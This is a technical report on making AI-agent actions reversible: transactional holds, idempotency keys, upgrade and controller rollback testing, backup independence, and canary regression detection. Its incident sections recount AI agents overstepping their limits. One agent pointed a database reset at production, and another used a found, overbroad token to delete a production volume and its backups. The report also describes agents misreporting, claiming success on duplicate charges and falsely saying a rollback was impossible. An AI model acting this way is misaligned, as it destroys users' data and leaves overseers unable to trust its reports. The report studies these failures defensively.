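Atomix also prevents agents from acting on outdated information. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*) that gives its place in the order. Each resource *r*, such as a customer's order, has a counter, *frontier*(*r*), which reaches a number only once every lower-numbered transaction involving *r* has finished. After the agent's last step, Atomix closes the transaction to further steps and lets it become final only when

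*frontier*(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed.

Suppose one of the shop's agents is cancelling an order while another is changing its delivery address and preparing a confirmation e-mail. If the cancellation has the lower number, the second agent's transaction waits for it. Atomix then detects that the order has changed since the second agent read it, aborts that transaction without sending the outdated e-mail, and tries again with the new information.

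Mohammadi and colleagues tested 500 e-mails that the system should have stopped, for example because a later step failed. Atomix sent none of them. A saga sent 400, and a method that restores a saved state and reruns the steps sent 200. Two other methods that hold e-mails until the end also sent none, so the delay itself seems to prevent the mistake. Every method delivered the other 500 e-mails, which it should have sent.

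The result also depends on correct labels. When the e-mail tool was wrongly labelled, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 e-mails. Atomix also doesn't assess whether an action is sensible. In another test, it let through all 22 invalid changes until the researchers added a separate check.

Another test made 30% of tool calls fail in customer-service tasks, a far higher rate than in a normal system. Agents using GPT-4.1 completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly with Atomix, 16 with the restore-and-repeat method and two with a saga. Atomix's clearest advantage over restore-and-repeat is therefore preventing unwanted messages rather than completing more tasks.

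### When a call may or may not have worked

The shop sends a £40 charge to its payment company and gets no reply. The charge may never have run, it may have gone through but the reply was lost, or it may still be in progress. The executor gets the same timeout in all three cases.

An idempotency key helps here because a service that supports such keys acts on each one at most once. The key is a unique label that the executor attaches to a request. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) compares the consequences of retrying and not retrying. The table applies that comparison to the charge, adds two kinds of refund, and shows what the customer has ultimately paid if the executor acts immediately.

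| Executor's next step | Charge never ran | Charge went through | Charge still in progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the same key | £40 | £40 | £40 |
| Retry with a new key | £40 | £80 | £80 |
| Do nothing | £0 | £40 | £40 |
| Refund that charge | £0 | £0 | £40 |
| Send £40 as a separate payment | −£40 | £0 | £0 |

If the charge is still in progress, the payment company finds nothing to refund and then takes the money. If the charge never ran, a separate payment gives the customer £40 that the shop never received. Only a retry with the original key gives the right result in every case, provided the executor attached the key to the first request and the key has not expired.

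RAC's published procedure doesn't address this problem. It retries errors that look temporary, which may include timeouts, without first checking whether the original call took effect.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that without an idempotency key, checking for a charge and retrying only if it's missing can't always prevent duplicates. Until a delayed request takes effect, every check gives the same answer as if the request had never arrived. An executor that always completes the task when a request never arrives must therefore resend it eventually, say after ten minutes. If the request is only delayed and takes effect after eleven minutes, the executor will already have resent it, and the customer will pay twice.

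This problem disappears if the service guarantees a maximum processing time, because the executor can wait until that time has passed and any charge would be visible, then check for it. None of the tools in Li's tests documented such a limit.

Those tests covered 25,930 attempts at tasks on simulated services, using nine recent models. When only the reply had been lost, the strongest models almost always checked before retrying and caused duplicates in 0.5% of attempts. When the request was still in progress, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of attempts. When the network delivered a request twice, the figure was 74%, because the agent saw an ordinary success.

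Adding support for keys to every tool that makes changes reduced duplicates across the tests from 28% to 4%. Agents attached keys in 98% of attempts, and the remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry. Where delays had no firm limit, keys worked better than even an hour of waiting per task. Agents reported success in 90% of the attempts that produced a duplicate, so an organisation can't rely on their reports to find duplicates.

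Some models also choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key and an invalid one. When they described the invalid key as an "alternative key string", the model used the correct key in 39 of 40 decisions. When they called it a "candidate recovery key", the model used the correct key in only 10. Two related models were right every time. Having ordinary software around the agent attach and reuse the key is safer. In Li's tests, this raised the share of tasks completed without duplicates to 99% when every tool accepted keys.

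### Deciding what to do after a timeout

Many services don't accept keys, so the executor has to choose between checking, waiting, retrying, compensating and asking a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making this choice. The method keeps a list of every state the system could be in, given the replies so far. It permits an action only if the action would be safe in all of those states, however unlikely. A planner then searches up to six steps ahead for the permitted action most likely to lead to a confirmed completion. The task counts as complete only when every state still on the list meets the goal and no pending request could change that.

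A compensation can time out like any other call. If the supplier's reply to the kettle cancellation never arrives, the shop can't assume that the order is cancelled or that it still stands. Under this method, the shop would check the order's status, wait if the supplier might still be processing the request, and check again. It also wouldn't compensate a step while a later step that depends on it still stands or may yet take effect.

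Zhu and colleagues compared the planner with three simpler methods in 37 simulated cases, using the same safety check for all four. Each method completed 28 cases, passed six to a person and left three unresolved. The planner's recovery actions had a slightly lower cost than those of one rule-based method (188 units against 192), but the planner took 9.5 seconds of computing time, compared with 0.14 seconds for that method. In one case, the original action had succeeded, but no method could confirm this because the service offered no way to look it up.

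Advice from the planner did help two small language models. They completed 30 of 58 cases with its recommendations and 9 with the same evidence alone. The number of unsafe actions they proposed, all of which the safety check blocked, fell from 317 to 123. Zhu and colleagues didn't test advice from the simpler methods, which might have worked just as well.

The safety check is the more useful part of this design, but it depends on an accurate list of possible outcomes and delays. In the experiments, every method received this list in advance. Real services rarely publish one, and a missing delay could make an unsafe retry look safe.

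### The cost of waiting and what remains irreversible

Holding effects back adds delay. In Chen and colleagues' 45 workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds when Cordon requested and received approval for the risky actions. The software itself can add very little delay, as with Atomix, which adds about 8 microseconds per step. But a transaction may have to wait for another agent that is using the same order, and if that agent hangs, the wait lasts until a time limit expires.

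Later steps may also need a result that doesn't exist yet. When Atomix holds an e-mail, it returns a "queued" status to the agent, which is usually enough for the agent to continue. A courier booking is harder to hold because the shop needs the tracking number for its message to the customer, and the courier issues one only after accepting the booking. Atomix therefore makes reversible bookings immediately. The agent gets a real confirmation, but the courier sees the booking before the task is final and may charge for cancelling it.

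Some companies offer temporary reservations that the customer later confirms or cancels, which provides a real result without a final commitment. This approach works only if the outside company supports it. Mohammadi and colleagues estimate that it takes about 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for an Atomix adapter.

A system that holds every effect must still release them eventually. If a task ends with a bank transfer and an e-mail, the transfer may succeed and the e-mail fail. Atomix can't guarantee that both succeed or both fail, because ordinary banks and mail servers have no shared way to commit. It retries the e-mail a limited number of times, then stops and records which effect went out. After a crash during release, Cordon may be unable to determine whether a message went out. It resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise flags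 it for review. This avoids sending a message twice, but some messages may go unsent.

Neither system can control a tool that bypasses it or take back information that somebody has already read. Errors that the final check misses also go out. If the shop's agent writes the wrong collection time in an otherwise valid e-mail, Atomix will hold the message until the task is complete and then send it with the wrong time.

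## Testing that the rollback works

A team may have kept the old version, saved a snapshot and written a compensation for every call, but never have run the rollback procedure. A written procedure records what its author expected to happen. It goes out of date whenever somebody changes the system it describes, and nobody notices because nothing breaks at that moment.

*OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects AI agents, includes a pre-upgrade checklist. The team confirms that the backup is readable, that it can roll back or recover the migration (the conversion of stored data), and that the old version is still available. Anyone can open a backup file in a minute, but confirming that a migration is reversible requires either reading the code and judging it or actually reversing the migration. A quick reading would miss that GitLab's sample undo restores a dropped column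 without its data, but the first real trial would reveal it.

### How a failed upgrade can block the way back

Much of the evidence about such trials comes from distributed systems, programs that run across many machines. In *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2021) collected 123 failures from the public bug reports of eight such systems, including the database Cassandra and the file system HDFS. They counted only failures that cannot occur without an upgrade, which excludes ordinary bugs in the new version. Of the 112 reports with enough information to tell, 70 (63%) described faults that developers had missed before release. Two thirds of the 123 failures affected all or most users, compared with 24% in an earlier study of failures of all kinds.

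In 63% of the cases, one version either couldn't read the data the other had written or misinterpreted it. Most of these incompatibilities involved stored data, the problem two-phase deployment is meant to prevent.

A Cassandra bug can break rollback even if the new version never serves a request. If a database contains tables in an old storage format, version 4.0 can't start after an upgrade from 3.11.4. Before it fails, it writes log files that make 3.11.4 crash when it tries to read them, so reinstalling 3.11.4 doesn't work. A plan to reinstall 3.11.4 if the upgrade failed would have looked reasonable to any reviewer.

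Most of these failures are easy to reproduce. None needed more than three machines, and nearly 90% occur every time the right operations run on the right pair of versions. Over 80% appear between consecutive versions, so a team doesn't have to test every combination. The sample provides less evidence about downgrades, because Zhang and colleagues searched for reports containing the word "upgrade" and, as they point out, users who escape a failure by downgrading may never report it.

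### Upgrading and downgrading under load

A team can build a demanding test from Amazon's practice of trying both the upgrade and the downgrade. For the online shop, the team would replace the servers one at a time, run the two versions together for a while, and let the new version write data. It would then return to the old version, restart it, and upgrade again, because what the first upgrade left behind can cause problems for the second. A test program would place orders and read them back throughout.

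The load matters because some failures happen only while a client is in the middle of an operation, so an idle test cluster wouldn't reveal them. In one HDFS bug, a client that is writing data waits 30 seconds for a storage machine to restart. An upgrade usually takes longer, so the client permanently marks the machine as bad, and new data may then have too few copies.

A test that stops once the upgraded system is running can also miss bugs that appear only after a restart. In another HDFS bug, the new version started normally from the old version's saved list of files, but later saved its own list with part of the index missing. The next time it started, it couldn't load that list, and all the files were lost.

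Zhang and colleagues automated part of this work in a tool called DUPTester, which reuses a system's existing tests as the load. It covers three scenarios, none of which includes a downgrade: stopping and upgrading the whole cluster, upgrading one machine at a time, and adding new machines to an old cluster. DUPTester found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. When they tried it on 15 known failures from their own collection, it triggered only five, mostly because the existing tests didn't perform the necessary operations.

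It also looks only for crashes and error messages, so it misses wrong answers. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cassandra upgrade after which a query for one row returns two. This happens only if somebody has dropped the table's last column and the row ends exactly at the edge of an index block. UpFuzz looks for such cases by generating many unusual tables and commands, upgrading the system, and comparing what the two versions return for the same query.

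UpFuzz found 15 new incompatibilities in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HDFS and the database HBase. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. DUPTester could not detect most of them. But the search can be slow. One bug took 120 hours to appear in the quickest run that found it, so finding no bugs in an afternoon of testing is weak evidence that there are none. UpFuzz also tests only small clusters that stop completely for the upgrade.

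Han and colleagues also ran UpFuzz on known bugs. One, in HDFS, appears on any downgrade between the affected versions, whatever the system has been doing, so a single trial downgrade would have exposed it.

### Controllers that never start the rollback

Teams that run a database on Kubernetes often use a controller to maintain it. A controller is a program that reads a declaration of the desired state and adjusts the system until it matches. (Kubernetes users call this program an "operator", which is easily confused with a human operator.) A declaration might specify three database servers with nightly backups. The executor can seemingly roll back a change just by resubmitting the previous declaration.

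Gu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Acto*, built a tool that tests whether resubmitting an earlier declaration restores the state it originally produced. After a declaration produces a healthy state, Acto submits a new one that changes one setting and anything that setting depends on. If the system ends up in an error state, Acto resubmits the first declaration and compares the result with the original healthy state, field by field. It ignores fields that vary from run to run and compares the remaining 71% to 81%.

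Acto found 56 new bugs in eleven popular controllers, and developers had confirmed 42 of them by publication. Ten of the bugs, spread across eight controllers, were failures to recover. Neither restarting the controller nor sending it a new declaration helped in those cases.

Gu and colleagues traced the recovery failures to controllers that wait until the system is stable before they start a new operation, a common precaution against colliding changes. A system in an error state may never become stable, so the rollback may never start. Suppose the shop's agent asks for a database server with more memory than any machine in the cluster has. The new server can't start. The agent submits the old declaration, and Kubernetes accepts it, as it would have in a dry run, but the controller keeps waiting for the new server, which will never be ready. Developers can't easily fix this, because a controller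 often can't distinguish a permanent failure from a slow start.

Acto also found 630 settings for which a controller accepted a mistaken value that put the system into an error state. In over 35% of these cases, rolling back couldn't repair the damage. That figure counts settings, including ones that people rarely change, so it doesn't measure how often real rollbacks fail. It still shows that "submit the old declaration" is a poor way to meet a gate's requirement for a rollback method.

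The developers' own tests were unlikely to catch this. Of 50 controller projects Gu and colleagues examined, only 17 had any tests that ran the controller together with the system it manages. In the four they studied closely, these tests covered about 1% to 2% of the available settings, and most started from a fresh installation. Acto took less than eight hours per controller on eight machines, so a team could run it overnight.

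By August 2024, Gu, Sun and colleagues (2024) had raised the count to more than 80 bugs. Gu (2026) studied 412 real failures in 13 controllers and found that 42% arose between the controller and the system it manages, whose critical operations are often poorly documented. If the documentation doesn't explain what an operation does, a team can't use it to learn how to reverse the operation.

Acto's built-in checks compare Kubernetes's stored descriptions of the system. They don't check the rows in the database, so a rollback that restored the right number of database servers but left half the orders missing could pass.

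### Making the rollback itself fail

Rehearsals usually start from a healthy system, but a real rollback starts from one that is already malfunctioning. The shop could test rollback under such conditions by stopping the executor when half the servers have returned to the old version. In other trials, the shop could fill the disk or revoke the executor's database password. After each fault, a restarted executor should either finish the rollback or stop and correctly report which version each server is running.

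*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) tested rollbacks under disturbance for embodied agents, which act through a body such as a robot's. After upgrading a component, the experimenters added sensor noise, delayed the agent's movements, changed the conditions it met, or combined all three. Across repeated sets of 48 attempts, 79.6% of the rollbacks succeeded, and results varied most when the disturbances were combined. After a rollback, the agents' task success recovered only partly. This is plausible because reinstalling an old component doesn't remove noise from a sensor. Similarly, rolling back a server won't fix a problem caused by a failing disk.

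This kind of test covers only the faults its designers thought of, at the moments they chose. About 11% of the failures in Zhang and colleagues' collection occurred only with particular timing. An executor that survives an interruption after the tenth server may not survive one while it is updating the database.

### Rehearsing on a copy

Generated test data tends to be cleaner than real data. A copy of the shop's database would contain orders written by forgotten versions of the software, and perhaps a table someone added by hand. The team can apply the change to the copy, reverse it, and compare every table with its original contents.

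A rehearsal on a copy can't test everything. The copy has no customer activity unless the team simulates it. The team also has to replace the courier and the payment company with stand-ins, so it won't learn whether the real courier would accept a cancellation. The person running the rehearsal may also have administrator rights that the agent won't have during a real rollback.

The most serious danger is that the "copy" is really production. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026) retells a developer's account of such a case from Reddit. In July 2026, the developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the database of a personal website and let it run commands and fix problems by itself. The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database structure, to compare two versions of that structure. For this, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow"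 database, which it empties and rebuilds from a folder of past migrations. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database.

Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared altogether because the outdated migrations folder didn't include them. Backups recovered only part of the data. With other sources, most of the information was recoverable, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and refill the database.

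The agent had treated the database as disposable, and recovery wouldn't have mattered if it had been. The simplest protection would have been to give rehearsals a separate login that can't open production. The tool could also refuse to empty any database that lacks a marker found only in disposable ones. Building an empty database from the migrations folder and listing its tables would have exposed the weakness in the recovery, because two tables would have been missing. The agent was trying to make roughly this comparison.

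### Restoring a backup and comparing the data

A restore test needs something to compare the restored data with. The live database won't do, because customers have changed it since the backup. The shop could proceed as follows:

1. When it makes the backup, it records the number of rows in each table and a checksum, a short value computed from the contents.
2. On the day of the test, it starts a clock and restores the backup into an empty database, using only the instructions and passwords that would be available in an emergency.
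3. It recalculates the row counts and checksums and compares them with the recorded ones.
4. It starts the shop's software on the restored data, places a test order, and stops the clock.

The third step catches a damaged or incomplete copy, and the fourth catches a missing password or a software version that can't read the data. But the checksums will still match if the data was already wrong when it was backed up. The procedure also works only if the backup still exists after the accident, which PocketOS couldn't count on.

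### PocketOS and the backups that disappeared

PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental firms, is the Railway customer whose production database an agent deleted in nine seconds. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to Friday, 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. The agent had been working in staging, a test environment, and guessed that deleting a storage volume would affect only that environment.

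PocketOS had backups of the volume. According to the provider's documentation, Railway's *Backups*, everything on a volume could be recovered, with daily copies kept for six days and monthly copies for 89 days. When the agent deleted the volume, the backups also disappeared from view. Crane then quoted a line from the documentation stating that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The newest copy he could still use was three months old.

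Crane restored it, and on Saturday the rental firms' customers arrived to collect cars for which there were no bookings. He spent the day helping the firms reconstruct their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Stripe, the payment company, went on billing newer client firms whose accounts were missing from the restored database. A restore test that checks only the database would miss this kind of mismatch.

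The data wasn't gone. Abdelwahab later explained that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fire or hardware failure, even for customers who haven't set up backups. Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovered data came from these or from the backups that looked unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back.

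Accounts of how long the recovery took seem to conflict because they measure different periods. According to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, about two days after the deletion. He and Railway's chief executive both said it had taken 30 minutes, but the chief executive counted from when the two men got in touch. Computing reported a 30-hour outage, which matches how long Crane had been waiting, when he wrote his post, for Railway to say whether recovery was possible.

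PocketOS would have learned more from a deletion drill than from an ordinary restore test, which might well have succeeded the week before and made the company feel safer. In a throwaway project, the team could have created a volume, backed it up, deleted it through the same interface with the same access token, and looked for the backup. Within minutes, it would have learned that the token could delete volumes, that deletion took effect immediately, and that deleting a volume also deleted its backups.

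The drill wouldn't have revealed the disaster backups, and customers had little reason to count on them. Ten days before the incident, mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026) asked Railway's forum for help with three months of lost data in *Volume accidentally overwritten*. The company's support bot answered that there were no snapshots beyond those that customers set up themselves. After Abdelwahab's article appeared, docrocket-mad asked for the disaster backups by name in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. A reply on the forum had already said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or switched on backups. A copy that only the provider can restore, at its own discretion, may help in an emergency but shouldn't count towards rollback readiness.

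An agent can also be too pessimistic about recovery. In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit wiped a startup's database and reportedly told the owner that a rollback was impossible. The owner tried one anyway, and it reportedly restored the data. Such a claim can be checked by attempting the restore, preferably into a separate database so that a failed attempt does no further harm. If the owner had trusted the agent, they would probably have re-entered the data by hand, and any later restore would have had to be merged with that work.

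### What makes a backup independent

Crane described Railway's volume backups as a copy "in the same blast radius as the original". A backup helps only if it survives the mistake that destroys the original data. A team can check several conditions for this before giving an agent access to production.

The agent's credentials shouldn't give access to the backup. The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task. Somebody had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could do anything in the account. Crane says Railway offered no way to restrict tokens by operation or environment. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project, but the token creation process didn't make the right choice obvious. Either way, the team should test whether any credential the agent could find gives access to the backup, including credentials nobody meant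 to give it.

Deletion rights need to be separated even where the logins already are. The account that writes the shop's nightly backup must be able to add files, but it doesn't need to remove old ones. If that account can delete files, an agent that gains access to it can destroy every copy. Backups can also be deleted indirectly, as happened when removing a volume removed its backups. Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, which gives people time to notice.

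The team also has to know the backup's age, because a restore loses any work done since the backup was made. A gate can block a risky change if the newest backup is too old. It should count only backups that the change could not delete. PocketOS's newest backup of that kind was already three months old before the agent did anything, and the team could have found this out by checking beforehand.

Somebody has to time a restore, starting from the moment the data disappears. For PocketOS, the technical work took half an hour, and most of the two days went on finding out whether recovery was possible and reaching somebody who could do it. A rehearsal that starts with an engineer already logged in to the backup system doesn't measure that time. One successful rehearsal is also weak evidence of how often later restores would succeed.

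Railway now recommends three layers of protection for production databases: scheduled volume backups, recovery to a chosen point in time, and logical dumps, which write the contents to a file that another database server can load. Its guide describes the dump as the layer the customer fully controls and can test cheaply. Storing the dump with another company also protects against failures of the provider as well as the agent. In 2024, Google Cloud deleted the infrastructure of an Australian fund that managed $124 billion, and the fund's copies within the region didn't protect it from the deletion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) reports that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with a third party. In May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, Google Cloud blocked Railway's own account and took the company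 offline. A Railway customer with a dump stored elsewhere could have started restoring it that day.

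## Detecting a regression after the change

A rehearsed rollback helps only if somebody notices that the change has gone wrong. Suppose the online shop's agent deploys a new version of the order service. A careful executor validates it in five steps:

1. *Record a baseline.* Before the change, the executor measures how the service normally behaves. At the shop, 0.5% of requests fail.
2. *Expose a canary.* It installs the new version on one server and leaves the others alone.
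3. *Compare the canary with a control.* The control is a server that still runs the old version and receives the same kind of traffic during the same minutes.
4. *Watch for the bake time.* Some faults take hours to appear.
5. *Accept or roll back.* A rule that the team wrote beforehand decides which.

AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* currently advises teams to define failure criteria in advance and to roll back automatically when a change meets them. An agent that chose the criteria after seeing the results could nearly always find some that its change did not meet.

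### Amazon's alarms

The simplest rule is an alarm with a fixed threshold, such as "roll back if more than 1% of requests fail". In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, AWS (2021) reprinted a 2020 article by the engineer Clare Liguori that describes how Amazon uses such alarms. Each small service has a high-severity alarm that combines limits on failed requests, response times, processor use, memory and disk space. The alarm pages the on-call engineer and also rolls back any deployment in progress. The rollback has often started before the engineer begins working on the problem.

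A change to one service can harm another, so the deployment system monitors an aggregate alarm for all the team's services. This alarm also covers automated tests that imitate customers. If it goes off in a region, the system rolls back every deployment the team has under way there.

Amazon first installs new code on "one box", a single machine or container that serves at most 10% of requests. If the failure rate on the one box rises from 0.5% to 5%, the rate for the whole region rises only to 0.95%, which is too low to trigger an alarm set at 1%. Amazon therefore sets separate alarms on the one box's measurements.

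The pipeline then keeps monitoring the change before moving to the next stage. The usual minimum is an hour for a one-box stage, 12 hours for the first group of regions and two to four hours for each later group. A worldwide deployment takes four or five business days. Because an hour at a quiet time may exercise little of the code, the pipeline can also wait for a minimum number of requests, such as 100 calls to a particular function. Many teams avoid deploying on Fridays, since some faults appear hours later and engineers respond more slowly at weekends.

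Liguori's article gives no figures for how many bad changes these alarms catch or how many good ones they reverse.

### Comparing with a control

Fixed thresholds work poorly when normal behaviour varies. If an online shop's pages slow down every Friday evening, a limit loose enough for Friday will miss a serious slowdown at four in the morning. Comparing the canary with a control avoids this problem, because Friday's traffic slows both.

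Meta uses both fixed limits and comparisons between a canary and a control. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's Service Health Checker, which checks every code and configuration change that enters production. Fixed limits catch gross failures, such as processor use above 90%. The engineers found comparisons more useful for slow-building faults and for measurements that vary with traffic. Fixed limits are still necessary because a comparison shows no difference when the canary and the control are both failing.

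A server that has just started has an empty cache, so it may respond slowly even if its code has no faults. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a widely used deployment tool, therefore advises against comparing a canary with long-running production servers. For a fair comparison, the team should start a fresh copy of the old version as the control at the same time as the canary, with the same size and traffic.

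Even a fair control may not show whether a change caused a regression when the data is also changing. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers machine-learning models that a team retrains because customers' behaviour has shifted. That behaviour may keep shifting during the comparison, and the new model may have learned from corrupted data. The paper therefore tests different comparison periods and rollback margins instead of using the customary values.

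### How many requests a comparison needs

Suppose the new version doubles the shop's failure rate from 0.5% to 1.0%. A short comparison can miss this by chance, because there is a 37% probability that none of 100 requests to the new version fail.

The standard formula for the number of requests needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a harmless change raises a false alarm one time in 20. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test detects a regression of this size four times in five. With rates of 0.005 and 0.01, the formula gives about 4,700 requests per group. The table assumes that the canary and the control each receive 10 requests a second.

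| Rise in failures | Requests per group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 5.0% | about 200 | 20 seconds |
| 0.5% to 1.0% | about 4,700 | 8 minutes |
| 0.5% to 0.6% | about 86,000 | 2 hours 23 minutes |

At night, with one request a second, detecting the doubled rate would take 78 minutes. The required bake time therefore depends on traffic and on the smallest regression the team wants to catch.

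A 5% false-alarm rate can also cause many unnecessary rollbacks when few changes are bad. If the shop makes 100 changes and two are bad, the test will on average catch 1.6 of the bad ones and raise false alarms on 4.9 of the 98 good ones, so three quarters of the rollbacks would be unnecessary. Watching more measurements increases the number of false alarms. With ten independent measurements, each tested at the 5% level, 40% of harmless changes would fail at least one test.

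### Why checking every minute causes false alarms

Waiting the full eight minutes exposes customers to a fault that may have been obvious after one. Running the test every minute and stopping as soon as it finds a difference can catch such a fault sooner, but it also makes false alarms more likely. The 5% error rate applies to a single test, and each additional check increases the overall chance of a false alarm.

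Eight independent tests would raise at least one false alarm 34% of the time. Here the chance after eight checks is about 18%, because each check reuses the earlier data. After an hour of checking every minute, the chance is about a third.

In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) of Netflix showed that running an ordinary statistical test repeatedly as data arrives can raise many false alarms. They simulated 100 comparisons between two identical versions and ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two ordinary tests, set to the 5% significance level, raised false alarms in 57 and 64 of the comparisons. Their sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, raised none.

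A sequential test that allows unlimited checks can work like a bet. The executor starts with an imaginary £1 and bets on each request to the canary that the failure rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1.0%. Each failure doubles the money, and each success reduces it by about 0.5%. If the true rate is still 0.5%, the bet is fair, so the money stays the same on average. The executor rolls back if the money ever reaches £20.

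*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes Ville's inequality as the formal guarantee behind this kind of monitoring. Under the inequality, a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting stake, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however often the executor looks. If the failure rate has doubled, the bet reaches £20 after about 1,700 requests on average, or just under three minutes. This simple version assumes that the normal failure rate is exactly 0.5%. Comparing with a live control takes more data because the control's rate is also uncertain.

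Lindon and colleagues' test compares whole distributions instead of averages, because the average delay before a film starts could stay the same while customers with slow connections wait much longer. The test draws a band of uncertainty around each version's distribution and reports a regression when the bands separate. The bands have to remain valid at every check, so they are wider than ordinary ones. With 5,000 observations, they are about twice as wide, and matching the ordinary width would take about four times as much data.

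*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) describes the same drawback. At the planned end of an experiment, the most popular sequential test is usually much less likely to detect a real difference than the best ordinary test. But a sequential test can stop early when the regression is large.

In two real canaries at Netflix, the test took 11 seconds to detect a fault that stopped films from playing and 65 seconds to detect an increase in start-up delay. Netflix's existing method would have taken 30 minutes or more. These are two selected successes at a company with enormous traffic, and the test takes longer when data arrives slowly, as it does for rarely used devices.

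Accepting a healthy canary also takes longer than rejecting a bad one. The test never proves that two versions are identical, so the team has to decide how large a difference it can ignore. Ruling out a gap of more than 5 percentage points anywhere between the two distributions can take about 52,000 observations per group, according to Lindon and colleagues' formula.

### Kayenta's scores

Netflix and Google released Kayenta, an open-source tool for judging canaries, in 2018. It grew out of Netflix's internal system, according to Google's *Introducing Kayenta*. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default method, which runs a Mann-Whitney test on each measurement to check whether one version's values tend to be higher than the other's. Kayenta marks a measurement as too high or too low only if the difference is significant at 98% confidence and large enough to matter.

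Kayenta then gives each group of measurements a score equal to the percentage that passed, and combines these scores in a weighted average. Suppose the shop gives errors a weight of 50, response times 30 and server load 20. If one of four response-time measurements fails and everything else passes, the total is 50 + 0.75 × 30 + 20 = 92.5. Spinnaker's suggested pass mark is 95, and its suggested lower limit is 75, below which the canary stops immediately. A score of 92.5 lets the canary continue, but the last run has to reach 95 for the canary to pass.

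Averaging can hide an important failure, so a team can mark a measurement as critical. If a critical measurement fails by a large enough margin, the total drops to zero.

A noisy measurement can pass despite a large change. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, more than the 20% the team allows, but the canary passes because the values vary too much to establish a difference. More data might settle whether there is one. Spinnaker recommends at least 50 data points per measurement and suggests starting with a three-hour canary that Kayenta evaluates every hour.

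A team can tell Kayenta to treat missing error counts as zeros, which makes sense if the service reports only errors that occur. If neither the old version nor the new one reports any errors, Kayenta finds the data identical and passes the measurement. But it would also pass if the monitoring system had stopped recording errors. The team could guard against this by also requiring a measurement that should never be empty, such as the number of requests.

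*ICAN-Deploy* (2026) tested a more abrupt monitoring failure in software for robots. Partway through each of 50 canaries, the experimenters crashed the program that supplied measurements. The deployment software rolled back every time. Without the code that handled the crash, the canary ended but the new version stayed active in all 50 runs.

Spinnaker's two guides give no precision or recall for Kayenta. Kayenta uses an ordinary Mann-Whitney test, which a team should run only once on a set of data. Netflix's developers kept running it early to catch regressions sooner, so the company invested in sequential tests.

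### Gandalf and the search for the cause

A canary comparison works best when one change happens at a time. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud had more than 300 deployments a day and about 45% of its clusters received several on the same day. When machines start to fail, the deployment system has to work out which change to stop, or whether failing hardware is the cause.

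Gandalf first looks for unusual numbers of faults, using the previous 30 days to estimate what is normal. It then gives each recent update a score for each type of fault:

score = Σ *wᵢ* × ln[(*Pᵢ* − *B* + 1) / (*B* + 1)]

*Pᵢ* is the number of faults in period *i*, which starts when the update reaches a machine, and *B* is the number in the 72 hours before that. The four periods are one hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and all the time since the update, with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. A period counts only if *Pᵢ* is greater than *B*.

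Suppose five faults occurred before an update and 40 after it. If all 40 occurred in the first hour, they fall within all four periods and the score is 15 × ln(36/6) = 26.9. If they all occurred between 24 and 72 hours after the update, only the last two periods count and the score is 3 × ln(36/6) = 5.4. Faults that began well before an update therefore lower its score, and faults soon after the update raise the score more than later ones do.

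Gandalf also checks where the faults occurred. If fewer than 80% of the affected machines had received the update during the period in question, it stops linking the faults to the update. This check raised precision by 77%. Finally, Gandalf determines whether the damage is widespread enough to stop the deployment.

The fast part of Gandalf analyzes data from the hour before and after each update and produces a decision in about five minutes. A slower part covers 30 days and takes about three hours to process new data. Neither processing time includes the delay before a fault appears. In one case, an update to networking software combined a new driver with old firmware on some machines, causing crashes 24 to 72 hours after installation.

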